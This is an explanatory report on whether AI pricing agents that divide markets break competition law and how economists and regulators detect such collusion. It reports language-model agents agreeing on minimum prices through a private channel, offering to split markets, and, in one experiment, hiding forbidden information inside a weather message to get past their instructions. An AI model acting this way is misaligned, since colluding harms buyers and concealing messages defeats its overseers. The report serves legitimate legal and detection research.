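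Fast entry can also help firms defend an agreement, because they can argue that outsiders would enter if the firms raised prices. The guidelines count an outsider as a potential competitor only if it could enter quickly enough for the threat to restrain the firms already in the market. Software makes this requirement easier to meet in theory, but an agent that can enter quickly may still stay out, as Lin and colleagues' agents did. Evidence that outsiders' agents had entered after earlier price increases would therefore be more convincing than evidence that they could enter.

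## Is a division unlawful if the agents never agreed to it?

The harm a division does to buyers doesn't determine whether it is lawful. The supermarket chains in *Topco* may have helped shoppers by dividing territories, but they broke the law because they had agreed to do it. In the two-product example with equal costs, buyers lose 700 when each firm drops a product, whether the firms signed a contract, exchanged a few hints or never communicated. The contract would be illegal and the hints might be, but if the firms never communicated, American and European competition law would usually not prohibit the division.

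### The telephone companies that stayed at home

The leading US case on a silent division of territory is the Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). The break-up of AT&T in 1984 created seven regional telephone companies, each with a monopoly on local service in its area. Mergers later reduced them to four, which allegedly controlled at least 90% of local service in the 48 contiguous states. In 1996 Congress opened these areas to competition. Each company had to share its network with newcomers, for example by selling them service at wholesale rates. Each could also enter its neighbours' areas, but none did so to any significant extent.

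William Twombly and Lawrence Marcus sued on behalf of telephone and internet subscribers. They alleged that the companies had agreed to obstruct newcomers and to stay out of each other's territories. They had no document or witness to prove an agreement, so they inferred one from the companies' behaviour.

The plaintiffs' best argument was that the companies stayed out of neighboring territories, where they had large advantages and, the plaintiffs said, especially attractive business opportunities. Richard Notebaert, the chief executive of one of the companies, Qwest, had reportedly said that competing in another company's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar", but that this didn't make it right. Turning down a profit on moral grounds suggests that he felt some obligation to his rivals. The plaintiffs also pointed out that the companies met regularly through trade associations.

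The Court dismissed the case by seven votes to two. It held that plaintiffs must allege enough facts to plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. The Court saw an "obvious alternative explanation" for the companies' behaviour, which was that they had been government-approved monopolies and were "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing".

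An economist might call that tacit collusion, because each company may have held back based on what it expected the others to do. The Court's explanation is innocent only in the legal sense that it involves no agreement, and subscribers would have paid just as much with or without one.

The plaintiffs had also weakened their own case. They alleged that the companies sabotaged newcomers with poor connections and excessive charges, which gave each company a good reason not to enter a neighbour's area as a newcomer. They also did not allege that doing so would have been more profitable than the companies' other projects. In his fuller remarks, Notebaert had reportedly given business reasons for staying out, saying that entering as a newcomer was not "a sustainable economic model" and that it would be unwise to rely on rules that might change.

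Justice Stevens replied in his dissent that Notebaert knew best what he had meant, so the plaintiffs should have been allowed to ask him. Stevens would not have let them search all the companies' files based on these allegations, but he would have made the companies answer the charge and let the plaintiffs question a few executives. The majority feared that even a limited inquiry would extend to thousands of employees and seven years of records, and that companies would settle weak claims to avoid the expense.

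When software makes the decisions, a firm's instructions to its agent and the agent's logs may be much easier to search than the memories of thousands of employees. But plaintiffs usually can't see these records until a court lets the case proceed, and *Twombly* requires them to plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before that.

The ruling is also narrower than it may appear, because the Court said that a similar pattern among large firms "could very well signify illegal agreement" in a traditionally unregulated industry that is easy to enter. Many online markets fit that description better than the telephone business did.

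### What counts as extra evidence?

American lawyers call the additional facts "plus factors". Courts commonly look for a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and communication between the rivals.

Conduct against self-interest is hard to identify because a patient firm that expects retaliation may do best to forgo a quick profit even without an agreement, as the two-product example showed. In a 2004 case about flat glass, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that evidence of motive and of conduct against self-interest may merely show that a few large sellers watch each other, so it gave more weight to evidence of an actual understanding.

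A firm's refusal to enter a market is stronger evidence of an agreement if the refusal would make no sense without one. Suppose a delivery firm's own forecasts show that ten towns would be profitable even if its rival retaliated as hard as possible. If the firm avoids those ten but enters less profitable towns elsewhere, fear of retaliation does not explain its choice.

Timing can also be evidence of an agreement. Both sides in *Twombly* accepted that a complaint could proceed if several competitors made complex and unprecedented pricing changes at the same moment for no other apparent reason. A comparable division would be two firms that share 50 towns each withdrawing from half of them on the same morning, leaving no overlap. If managers did this, most people would suspect they had talked beforehand. The inference is weaker for software, because one agent can notice the other's withdrawal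 and respond within seconds. An investigator would need precise times to see whether one moved first.

### Contact without a contract

European law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dyes, the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an actual agreement.

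The Court developed the idea in 1975, in a case about sugar producers accused of protecting each other's home markets. A firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do and what it expects them to do. But it must decide its policy independently, and it may not have direct or indirect contact with a competitor that influences the competitor's conduct or reveals its own plans. An authority must also show that the firms acted on the contact. The Court later allowed authorities to presume this when a firm stays in the market after receiving such information, unless the firm proves otherwise.

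Suppose one delivery firm's agent tells another's that its firm plans to leave the north of a city and concentrate on the south. The second agent doesn't reply, but a week later its firm leaves the south. In the United States, a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the second firm had accepted an offer. In Europe, the message and the withdrawal could be enough unless the second firm showed that the message had not influenced it.

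The two systems are much closer when the agents have had no contact. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the European Court of Justice held that parallel behaviour proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Lexgo's *Agentic AI* accordingly treats purely parallel conduct as lawful, but notes that authorities have long struggled to distinguish it from illegal signalling.

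Applied to agents, these rules give different answers depending on how the division came about:

| How the division came about | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The agents exchange messages and settle on a division | Probably an agreement, though the software's role leaves room for argument | Probably an agreement or concerted practice |
| The agents only watch each other's output | Not covered by Section 1 | Not covered by Article 101 |
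| One vendor supplies both agents | Illegal if the firms knowingly join a common plan | Illegal if the firms knowingly coordinate through the vendor, even without an agreement |
| Each owner tells its agent to avoid the other firm | Illegal per se if the owners agreed, lawful if each decided alone | Illegal if the owners agreed or coordinated through contact, lawful if each decided alone |

### Agents that message each other

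In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices. A competition lawyer would recognise an agreement if two managers had exchanged those messages, but because software sent them, the firms could argue that no person had agreed to anything.

That defence looks weak in Europe. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction, so the firm remains liable for what the algorithm does. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from a forum of four UK regulators, also states that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that uses it. The UK's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* says businesses are responsible if an agent does something illegal. That guidance covers consumer law, which doesn't require an agreement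 between rivals, so it supports the principle but doesn't settle the question under competition law.

American contract law offers another way to find an agreement. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. States wrote that rule for ordinary transactions, and a federal court need not apply it in a Sherman Act case. But it would be odd to let a firm enforce a contract its agent made and also deny that the agent could make an agreement.

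The owner's knowledge matters more in a criminal case. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1978 that a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act requires intent. An owner that did not know what its agent was doing would therefore be hard to prosecute successfully, though customers might still sue it for three times their losses.

An offer to divide a market, like the one an agent made in Anthropic's experiment, is not an agreement under Section 1 if nobody accepts it. The FTC can still act under a separate law, the FTC Act, and has treated invitations to collude as an unfair method of competition.

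Hidden messages would be just as illegal as open ones but harder to find. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather.

### Agents that only watch each other

If two real firms' agents divided products without communicating, as Lin and colleagues' agents did, neither Section 1 nor Article 101 would normally apply, however much buyers lost. This holds even if each agent stays out of the other's products because it expects retaliation, since a firm is allowed to consider how its rival will probably react. Customers would have no case without evidence of an agreement, contact or some other offence.

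Cases are difficult when a market action is also a message. In American auctions of radio licences in the 1990s, some bidders ended their bids with the code number of another area, apparently to tell a rival to stop bidding there. The U.S. Department of Justice sued three companies over this in 1998, and all three settled. Those numbers had no use except to communicate, but a brief price cut in a rival's home market is more ambiguous, because it might be a threat, an experiment or an attempt to win customers.

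An agent could find such signals by trial and error, without anyone intending them. Under European law, it matters whether firms *knowingly* cooperated, and it isn't clear whose knowledge would count if the signal meant something only to the software. The agent's notes might help if they recorded why it cut the price.

### One vendor, several rivals

Rival firms will often buy agents from the same company, so a shared supplier alone is poor evidence of an agreement between them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) by the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority.

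American courts look at what the firms knew. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions that would hurt cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, because each knew that the plan depended on the others and took part anyway. By contrast, in 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the court held that the separate licences did not restrain trade in hotel rooms.

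A similar European case involved travel agencies in Lithuania. The operator of their shared booking system messaged them that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The European Court of Justice held in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part, unless they had, for example, publicly objected or reported it. It also held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

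The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose software gives each of two delivery firms its own district. If the vendor announces this feature and both firms keep using the software, that could be evidence that they accepted the division. If the vendor trained the agents on both firms' confidential plans, the firms may also have exchanged information illegally. The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody told it that the recommendation did. Vendors can be liable too, for instance if they use rivals' confidential information to advise each of them.

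Responsibility is least clear when the vendor shares no data and has no plan, but two copies of its model still divide the market. This happened with Lin and colleagues' agents. The vendor would bear more responsibility if it learned that its agents were dividing the market and advertised the higher profits, though a plaintiff would still need to connect the customers to a common plan.

### Owners who order their agents to avoid a rival

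If a firm decides alone which towns its agent must avoid, because deliveries there lose money or because it fears a price war, it has not agreed to anything. If it decides after speaking to its rival, the division is illegal even if the agent never competed in those towns, as *Palmer* shows. The agent then only carries out the plan. In 2016 the CMA acted against two online poster sellers that had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

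Written instructions can reveal a motive that managers would once have kept to themselves. An instruction such as "Stay out of Leeds as long as they stay out of York" would show that a firm expected something in return, but a court might still find that the firm had only guessed how its rival would behave. Matching lists at both firms, created on the same day, would be much stronger evidence of an agreement. Investigators should therefore ask both firms for current and earlier versions of their instructions, as well as the agents' logs.

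If the owners did agree, both firms are liable, and the people who arranged it may be as well. British law allows fines of up to 10% of a firm's annual turnover, and individuals can be prosecuted or disqualified as directors.

### Should the law still require an agreement?

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke distinguish four uses of algorithms in *Virtual Competition* (2016) and a 2017 article: carrying out an agreement between people, coordinating through a shared algorithm or data hub, reacting predictably to rivals, and learning to coordinate without any human intending it. Existing law covers the first and much of the second. For the third, when firms choose predictable algorithms to soften competition, Ezrachi and Stucke suggest using evidence of that intent to bring a case under the ban on unfair methods of competition. They are less sure what to do about software that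 learns to coordinate on its own, which may involve neither agreement nor intent. Marty (2026) similarly concludes in *Les ententes algorithmiques* that whether competition rules are adequate depends on the type of cartel.

Their suggestion faces an obstacle in American law. In 1984 a federal appeals court overturned an FTC ruling against makers of petrol additives that had independently adopted similar pricing practices. The court required evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or of the lack of an independent business reason. An owner that told its agent only to maximize profit would have an independent business reason.

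The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a larger change in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). Courts look for communication partly because they can't observe managers' strategies, but they can examine an algorithm, or feed it data and see how it responds. Harrington would therefore make pricing algorithms illegal in themselves if they sustain high prices by rewarding rivals for restraint and punishing them for competing. Researchers would first have to work out which features distinguish these algorithms from competitive ones, so that a ban did not also cover software that lowers prices.

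Applied to market division, this proposal would cover agents that avoid each other's territory because each threatens to retaliate. It might not cover Xu and colleagues' Q-learning programs, which divided customers without punishing anyone. A rule based on outcomes would cover them, but it could also cover a firm that stayed out of a territory because its costs were high.

Defenders of the present law doubt that a court could order a suitable remedy. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a firm with few rivals can't sensibly ignore how they will react, so ordering it to ignore them would mean ordering it to behave irrationally. Territories make the problem worse, because a judge might have to decide which towns each firm should enter. In *Twombly*, the US Supreme Court quoted a leading treatise's statement that no firm enters every market that looks profitable to an outsider.

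The remedy is less far-fetched when software makes the decisions. A court cannot order a manager to forget about retaliation, but it could order a firm to use a program that ignores it, such as the one Deshpande and Jacobson tested. The court would not have to choose any towns, though it would have to make sure that the program had accurate costs and that the firm did not give it a list of forbidden markets.

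There is also little evidence of harm outside the laboratory. The DRCF notes that the experiments in which language models colluded or divided markets all took place under controlled or simulated conditions. The CMA cites a few studies of real markets, including German petrol stations, but these are about pricing. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to ban whole types of agent yet, but a weaker reason to keep regulators from inspecting them, since agents that successfully divide a market without communicating leave little for outsiders to find.

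California has made a smaller change. Since January 2026, plaintiffs suing under its competition law no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. They must still plausibly allege an agreement, so the change helps customers who suspect a secret deal but not customers of sellers whose agents merely watched each other.

### What French and British authorities said in 2026

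The July 2026 opinion *AI agents*, from the French Autorité de la concurrence, is mostly about access to users, data and technical standards. It also reports that firms and others the authority consulted had raised the risk of algorithmic collusion. That risk could become real in online shopping if agents begin to take part in price negotiations, which would also give them a channel for the kind of contact that Article 101 covers.

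The authority recommended enforcing existing rules fully, trying non-binding guidance first where an innovation needs specific measures, and making any new rules at EU level. It did not propose a new offence. Most of those it consulted also preferred stable rules, partly because new standards take too long to develop in a fast-moving field.

British regulators have addressed coordination more directly. In March the DRCF warned that harm can arise from the way a whole network of agents interacts, even if each agent looks harmless on its own, which makes it difficult to say who is responsible. It cited Lin and colleagues' experiment as an example of language models dividing markets. The DRCF's paper was meant to encourage discussion and does not set policy. In *AI and Consumer Markets*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig nevertheless sees a clear move towards using UK competition law to examine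 how agents deal with each other.

In October the same regulators published DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use the agents. Its subject is different from rival sellers' agents that divide a market, but it also starts from current law.

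In the UK, the CMA says it may also be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation, without establishing whether the businesses reached a common understanding. If two firms' agents had silently divided a region, it could look at the effect on customers and require changes. Such an investigation does not punish firms for past conduct, so customers might get more choice in future but no compensation for the prices they had paid.

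## Can market data show whether costs or collusion explain who serves whom?

Customers who suspect that sellers have divided a market often have no documents or witnesses, so they start with records of bids, prices and sales. These records may show the same sellers serving the same customers year after year, but that can also happen under competition. A dairy ten miles from a school spends less on delivery than one sixty miles away, so it should keep winning the school's contract even if both bid as low as they profitably can.

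School milk contracts in Ohio show how little a list of winning bidders reveals about why they won. In 1993 executives of two dairies confessed to rigging bids for contracts with public schools, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Case Study* (2015). The dairies had agreed not to compete with whichever firm had won a school district's contract the year before, and where necessary they submitted deliberately high bids to make sure that firm won again. The state sued 13 dairies on behalf of 451 school districts, and the case settled before trial.

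Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, examined Ohio bids from 1980 to 1990. When the only bidders were accused dairies from around Cincinnati, the incumbent won about 86% of the time, excluding two years when the cartel had broken down. When no accused dairy bid, the incumbent still won 81% of the time. An investigator could hardly have identified the cartel from those figures, or from the concentration index, which measures only how much each firm sells. Researchers therefore look for features of the bids that costs can't explain.

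### Do bids rise with the cost of delivery?

In 1999, the economists Porter and Zona examined whether the Ohio dairies' bids followed their costs. It costs more to truck milk to distant schools, so a dairy that isn't colluding should generally bid higher for them.

Suppose a dairy's costs are 12 cents per half-pint plus 0.02 cents for every mile of delivery, or 12.2 cents for a school 10 miles away and 13.2 cents for one 60 miles away. With a margin of 1 cent, it bids 13.2 and 14.2 cents. If neighbouring dairies promise not to compete for the nearby school, it can raise that bid to 14.6 cents. It still bids 14.2 cents for the distant school, where it competes with dairies outside the agreement. Its bids now fall with distance even though its costs rise.

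Porter and Zona found that a control group's bids were consistent with competition but the accused dairies' bids were not. According to Kawai and colleagues' summary, the accused dairies bid more aggressively against outsiders in distant districts than against each other around Cincinnati. Porter and Zona estimated that collusion had raised prices by about 6.5%, roughly the cost of trucking the milk 50 miles. Gabrielli and Willington (2020), in *Assessment of Collusion Damages in First Price Auctions*, later estimated the damages at around 7%, using a method that needs no data from unaffected markets.

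An innocent dairy can fail this test. If it has the only plant in an area, it can charge more nearby because its rivals have far to drive, so the analysis must include the rivals' distances too. Delivery routes can also make the results misleading. Marshall notes in *Impact of Delivery Synergies on Bidding in the Georgia School Milk Market* that dairies are said to save substantially by serving a district next to one they already serve. A dairy may therefore bid low far from its plant only because its trucks already pass by.

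A careful cartel could pass this kind of test by having the designated loser calculate its real delivery cost and add a fixed premium, so that its bids rise with distance as a competing firm's would. Some cartels don't do this. In an earlier study of road paving, Porter and Zona found that the losing bids of suspected cartel members did not respond to costs.

### Do rivals' bids move together?

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, studied firms that seal road surfaces with oil and crushed rock in Minnesota and the Dakotas. The owner of the largest firm had received a one-year prison sentence for bid rigging in the mid-1980s. The main tests used 138 auctions from 1994 to 1998 and went as follows:

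1. Divide each bid by the government engineer's estimate for the job, so that large and small jobs are comparable.
2. Estimate how this ratio depends on the firm's distance from the job, its spare capacity, its experience in that state, and its rivals' distance and capacity. Firms that had used up their capacity, for example, bid higher than idle ones by about 17% of the estimate.
3. For each pair of firms, take the part of their bids that these factors leave unexplained, and check whether the two firms' unexplained parts move together.
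4. Check whether the two firms respond in the same way to the same costs.

Competing firms estimate their costs separately, so their bids should be independent once the analysis accounts for everything the firms all know. If two competing firms swapped locations and workloads, their bids should swap too. Cartel members' bids may not follow this second pattern, because members bid less aggressively against each other.

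Of the 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four auctions, four failed the test of independence at the 5% level, when about one would fail by chance. Three of the four had met in no more than 15 auctions. The fourth had met in 67, and the unexplained parts of the two firms' bids had a correlation of −0.52. A negative correlation fits a scheme in which one firm bids high whenever the other wants the job. One other pair failed the test of equal responses, about as many as chance would produce.

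Bajari and Ye then calculated the markups that the bids implied, with and without collusion by the two suspicious pairs. Two industry experts had told them that half of all markups were below 5% and almost none were above 15%. If either pair had colluded, a fifth of markups would have exceeded 16%, compared with 10% under competition. They concluded that competition was by far the better explanation. However, both experts ran large firms that bid in this market, so they were not ideal sources on whether its large firms were overcharging.

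The tests can wrongly suggest collusion when the analyst overlooks a cost. Many pairs of firms failed at first, until contractors pointed out that firms bid lower in states whose regulations they know well. Two firms that always use the same subcontractor's quote can also have correlated bids without colluding.

A cartel could pass both tests if each member worked out its competitive bid and multiplied it by 1.1. The bids would still be independent and the firms would respond alike, but buyers would pay 10% more. Bajari and Ye knew of no documented cartel that had passed both tests. They also proved that if the factors affecting costs never vary, bids alone usually can't distinguish competition from a cartel that includes only some of the firms.

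### Steady shares and shifting shares

Firms that divide a market do not always keep steady shares. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) compared two school-milk cartels of the 1980s and found steady shares in Texas but not in Florida. The Texas dairies divided the contracts, while those in Florida also paid each other for staying out or submitting bids meant to lose.

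| | Texas | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that the incumbent won | 79% | 41% |
| One cartel member's share of all contracts | Rose gradually from 15% to 27% in ten years | 33% in 1982, 1% in 1983, 19% in 1984 |
| Typical variation in members' shares of contracts (standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) | 0.28 | 0.81 |

If cartel members don't pay each other, each one needs a reliable supply of contracts to make staying in the cartel worthwhile. Payments let a member give up most of its contracts for a year and still profit, so an investigator looking only for steady market shares would have missed the Florida cartel.

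Pesendorfer also considered innocent reasons for the steady shares in Texas. An average of 5.8 firms bid in each county, and about four of them won something there, which suggests the dairies were not too far apart to compete. Dairies outside the Texas cartel bid about 2% less where they had won the year before, as one would expect if experience lowers costs, but cartel members' winning bids were 3.9% higher in districts they had won the year before than elsewhere.

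Proof that the cheapest supplier serves each customer would not rule out collusion. Cartel members could each rank all the contracts by how cheaply they can serve them, then give each contract to the member that ranked it highest. Pesendorfer showed that with many contracts, this scheme earns a cartel almost as much as it could get, because most of the work goes to low-cost members. Texas awarded more than a hundred contracts a year, which may have been enough for the scheme to work this well.

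All the accused firms had pleaded guilty, so Pesendorfer took their collusion as given. Honest firms might also have steady shares simply because their plants stay in the same place and the same size, and the comparison doesn't show how often this happens. A cartel that wants shifting shares can use payments between its members, if it can hide them. Bajari and Ye report that firms in the road-sealing business had disguised payments as rent for equipment they never rented.

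### Firms that barely won and firms that barely lost

Kawai and colleagues compare firms that barely won an auction with firms that barely lost one, which removes the effect of cost differences without measuring costs. A low-cost firm wins more often than a high-cost firm, but when two bids are almost equal, both firms should be equally likely to have the lower one.

The following figures, which are invented, show why. They give two firms' chances of winning with different bids:

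| Bid | Low-cost firm's chance of winning | High-cost firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 82% | 22% |
| 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 101 | 78% | 18% |

Suppose the low-cost firm bids 100. It barely wins if the best rival bid falls between 100 and 101, which has a chance of 80% − 78%, or 2%. It barely loses if the best rival bid falls between 99 and 100, which has a chance of 82% − 80%, also 2%. So it wins half of its close contests. The high-cost firm also wins half of its own close contests, although it wins only a fifth of its auctions overall. If D(b) is the chance of winning with a bid of b, the chance of winning a contest decided by less than a small amount e is

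(D(b) − D(b + e)) / (D(b − e) − D(b + e)),

which approaches one half as e shrinks, provided that D changes smoothly.

Kawai and colleagues also argue from incentives. A firm that expected to lose most of its close contests could win them by cutting its bid very slightly, at almost no cost. Competing firms would do this, so none should expect to win much less than half of its close contests. Since only one firm can win each contest, no firm can win much more than half either. A cartel member whose turn it is to lose would not make this cut.

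To see how the test works, imagine two regions where delivery firms bid for 200 contracts, each with one incumbent and one challenger. The figures are again invented. In one region the firms compete, and in the other they usually let the incumbent win:

| Margin of victory | Contracts | Incumbent wins, firms compete | Incumbent wins, firms allocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5% | 120 | 108 | 96 |
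| 1% to 5% | 60 | 42 | 45 |
| Under 1% | 20 | 10 | 19 |
| All | 200 | 160 | 160 |

Incumbents win 80% of contracts in both regions. In the region with competition, their advantage disappears in the closest contests, where they win 10 out of 20. In the region with allocation, they win 19 of the 20 closest contests, which would happen only about once in 50,000 times if each contest were a coin toss.

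Few bids in real data are almost exactly equal, so the researchers plot a characteristic, such as whether the bidder is the incumbent, against the margin by which it won or lost. They fit one line to the winners and another to the losers, and measure the jump between the lines where the margin is zero. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. An investigator who suspects that firms have divided territory can use the same method, with distance as the characteristic, to test whether firms that barely won are closer to the job than those that barely lost.

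### What the close bids showed in Ohio and Japan

In Ohio, close bids distinguished the accused dairies from the others much better than overall winning rates had. Accused dairies that barely won were 38 percentage points more likely to be the incumbent than those that barely lost, again excluding the two years when the cartel had broken down. Among the other dairies the difference was 7 points, which could easily be chance. The estimate for the accused dairies is imprecise because it rests on only 266 bids, and the data are consistent with anything from about 2 to 73 points. The researchers also knew the cartel's rule in advance, so they knew which characteristic to test.

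Their other data came from 11,207 auctions for construction work, held by 16 municipalities in the Tohoku region of Japan between 2004 and 2018. Nobody had charged the bidding firms with collusion over these contracts. Here the researchers also tested for rotation, where firms take turns winning. Rotation can happen without collusion, because a firm with a backlog of recently won work has higher costs and should bid higher. But if firms are competing, that effect should also disappear in close contests.

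Firms that barely won had less backlog than firms that barely lost, and were 18 percentage points more likely to be the incumbent. The backlog gap appeared only among bids above the typical winning level, where one would expect a cartel to operate. The incumbency gap also appeared among low bids, which fits collusion less well, though some of those bids may have been collusive. As a check, the researchers compared the second-lowest bidder with the third-lowest and found no significant gap in backlog or incumbency. A cartel has no reason to care about the order of the losers, but if the method had failed to remove cost differences, a gap could well have appeared there too.

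### How the close-bid test can go wrong

Competing firms can fail the test if they know each other's costs and can bid for free. As in the earlier example of price competition, a firm with a cost of 40 would bid just under its rival's cost of 50 and narrowly win every time. Kawai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming preparing a bid costs something, so a firm certain to lose wouldn't bid.

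A cartel can avoid the test if only its chosen winner bids. In one of the researchers' theoretical examples, three firms take turns to bid the highest price that the buyer will accept while the other two stay away, so there are no close contests to examine. *Single Bidders and Tacit Collusion in Highway Procurement Auctions* approaches this problem by working out the area that each asphalt plant could serve, and therefore which firms could have bid for each paving job. The analyst can then ask whether costs explain why some of them didn't. Not bidding is closer to what Lin and colleagues' agents did, since each dropped a product entirely.

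If the designated losers in a cartel still bid, the cartel could tell them to stay well above the winner, but this creates a different suspicious pattern because the lowest bid stands apart from the rest. *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (2021) reports that in Swiss cartel cases, the gap between the two lowest bids widened while the gaps between losing bids narrowed. The cartel could instead let someone other than the incumbent win some of the contracts, but this would be harder to coordinate and would lose some of the benefit of giving work to low-cost members.

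In Kawai and colleagues' theory, failing the test means that a tiny change in one firm's bid can sharply change another's future profits, as it would if firms retaliated against anyone who undercut the designated winner. This does not prove an agreement, because firms could reach that situation by agreeing to it or by watching each other. Both American and European law distinguish between the two.

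### How many alarms are false?

Competition authorities call tests of this kind screens and use them to decide where to investigate. Screens have uncovered at least one cartel, in the See-Gaster region of Switzerland, according to *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020). More recent screens combine several statistics about the bids in a program trained on known cartels. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) reports that one such program was wrong about 11% of the time in tests on data from a cartel in Okinawa, Japan, and that a newer method improved on it by two to six percentage points.

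A screen with an error rate of 11% can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, 50 of which contain a cartel, and the error rate is the same for markets with and without cartels. The screen would flag about 45 of the cartels and 105 of the competitive markets, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if the next step is to request documents, but not if it is a fine. *Detecting Cartels* takes a similar view. It doubts that economic analysis alone could discover and prosecute a cartel, but sees a larger role for it in choosing which industries to examine.

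### What changes when agents set the prices

AI agents can leave better records than milk salesmen did. A log may show every price an agent considered and every contract it looked at but didn't bid on, which helps when a cartel's designated losers don't bid at all. In a simulation, the researchers also set the costs themselves, so they can't overlook one as Bajari and Ye did at first.

They can also repeat the experiment. If incumbents win 14 of 20 close contests, chance remains a plausible explanation, since a fair coin would land heads at least 14 times in 20 flips about 6% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for 140 wins in 200, provided the contests are independent. Xu and colleagues' Q-learning programs rarely experimented by the end of a session, so the results of 200 close contests from one session might all reflect a single chance event early on. Researchers should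 therefore count sessions rather than rounds.

Shared models make the test for correlated bids much less reliable. Suppose two delivery firms use copies of a model that overestimates fuel costs on hilly routes. Both will bid too high on the same routes, even if they aren't colluding. An analyst could compare them with firms that use the same model but serve different regions and so never compete with each other. If those firms' bids are equally correlated on similar routes, the shared model is probably the reason. Firms that use copies of one model may also pass the test of equal responses when they aren't competing, because the copies respond alike either way.

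The close-bid test is less affected by shared errors, since an error that raises both bids equally favours neither firm. But copies of the same program can fail it for another reason. Suppose both add 10% to their costs, which are 100 for the incumbent and 101 for the challenger. The incumbent wins every time, by 110 to 111.1. A competing firm would notice and lower its bid, but a program that always adds 10% would not. Xu and colleagues' programs had a similar weakness, because they never learned that undercutting would be profitable. A jump in the test would correctly show that competition had failed, but it would be wrong to attribute that failure to a threat or an agreement.

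Many online markets also lack the conditions that the test assumes. An agent can submit a price at almost no cost and can often see its rival's price first. The seller with lower costs may then always price just below the other, as in the example with known costs of 40 and 50. The test is therefore more reliable for agents that submit sealed bids than for those that continually adjust public prices.

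Lin and colleagues' agents chose quantities, so there are no close bids to compare, but an analyst can still ask Porter and Zona's question by checking whether output follows costs. In the two-product example, if a firm that was competing saw its unit cost for a product fall from 50 to 40, it would increase its output of that product from 26.7 units to 40, and its rival would cut back from 46.7 to 40. If the firm kept selling nothing after its cost fell, high costs could no longer explain why it stayed out, though an analyst couldn't tell from sales records alone whether it had noticed the opportunity.

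## Can one test the agents themselves by making one of them break the pattern?

When software agents make the decisions, researchers can copy the whole market, change one agent's move in the copy and compare the results. They can then see what a firm would have earned in a market it never entered and how its rival would have responded, which sales records can't show. Nobody can rerun a year of business this way when people make the decisions.

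Harrington notes in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents* that a program's pricing strategy is written in its algorithm. Reading the algorithm is little help, though, when the strategy is spread over millions of numbers in a neural network. Anyone with a copy of the program can still watch what it does.

### Copying a market and changing one move

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu use a forced-deviation test to check whether agents punish a rival that cuts its price. In their pricing game, two firms make similar products at a cost of 1 a unit. Firms that care only about the current period charge about 1.47 each, while a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93.

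Suppose both agents have settled on a price of 1.81. The researchers copy the market, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they replace one agent's price with 1.63, a cut of 10%, for one period. Both agents then choose freely again. If the rival drops to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut, and the researchers record a response of 1 per unit of the cut.

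Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs could differ by chance. To prevent this, the original and the copy use the same random numbers, called shared seeds, and should stay identical until the forced cut. Tran and Yu checked this by copying markets without forcing a cut. The rival made the same choice in both versions in 94–98% of cases when the researchers ran the model themselves, but in only 23–45% when they used OpenAI's service, which follows seeds only approximately. The mismatches added noise to the results but did not bias them.

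When a firm cuts its price and its rival follows, the rival isn't necessarily punishing it. The cut draws away some of the rival's customers, so even a rival that cares only about current profit should lower its price somewhat, in this game by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response than that, and also check whether the cut loses money. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, found that such ordinary responses typically made up a third to a half of what looked like punishment.

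### Checks on the test

Tran and Yu also run placebos, which are agents that cannot collude because they either care only about the current period or have no rival. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* had inferred punishment partly from the way a firm's price followed its rival's previous price. One placebo, a language model told to maximize only current profit, produced the same pattern more strongly than GPT-4 had, which weakens that inference.

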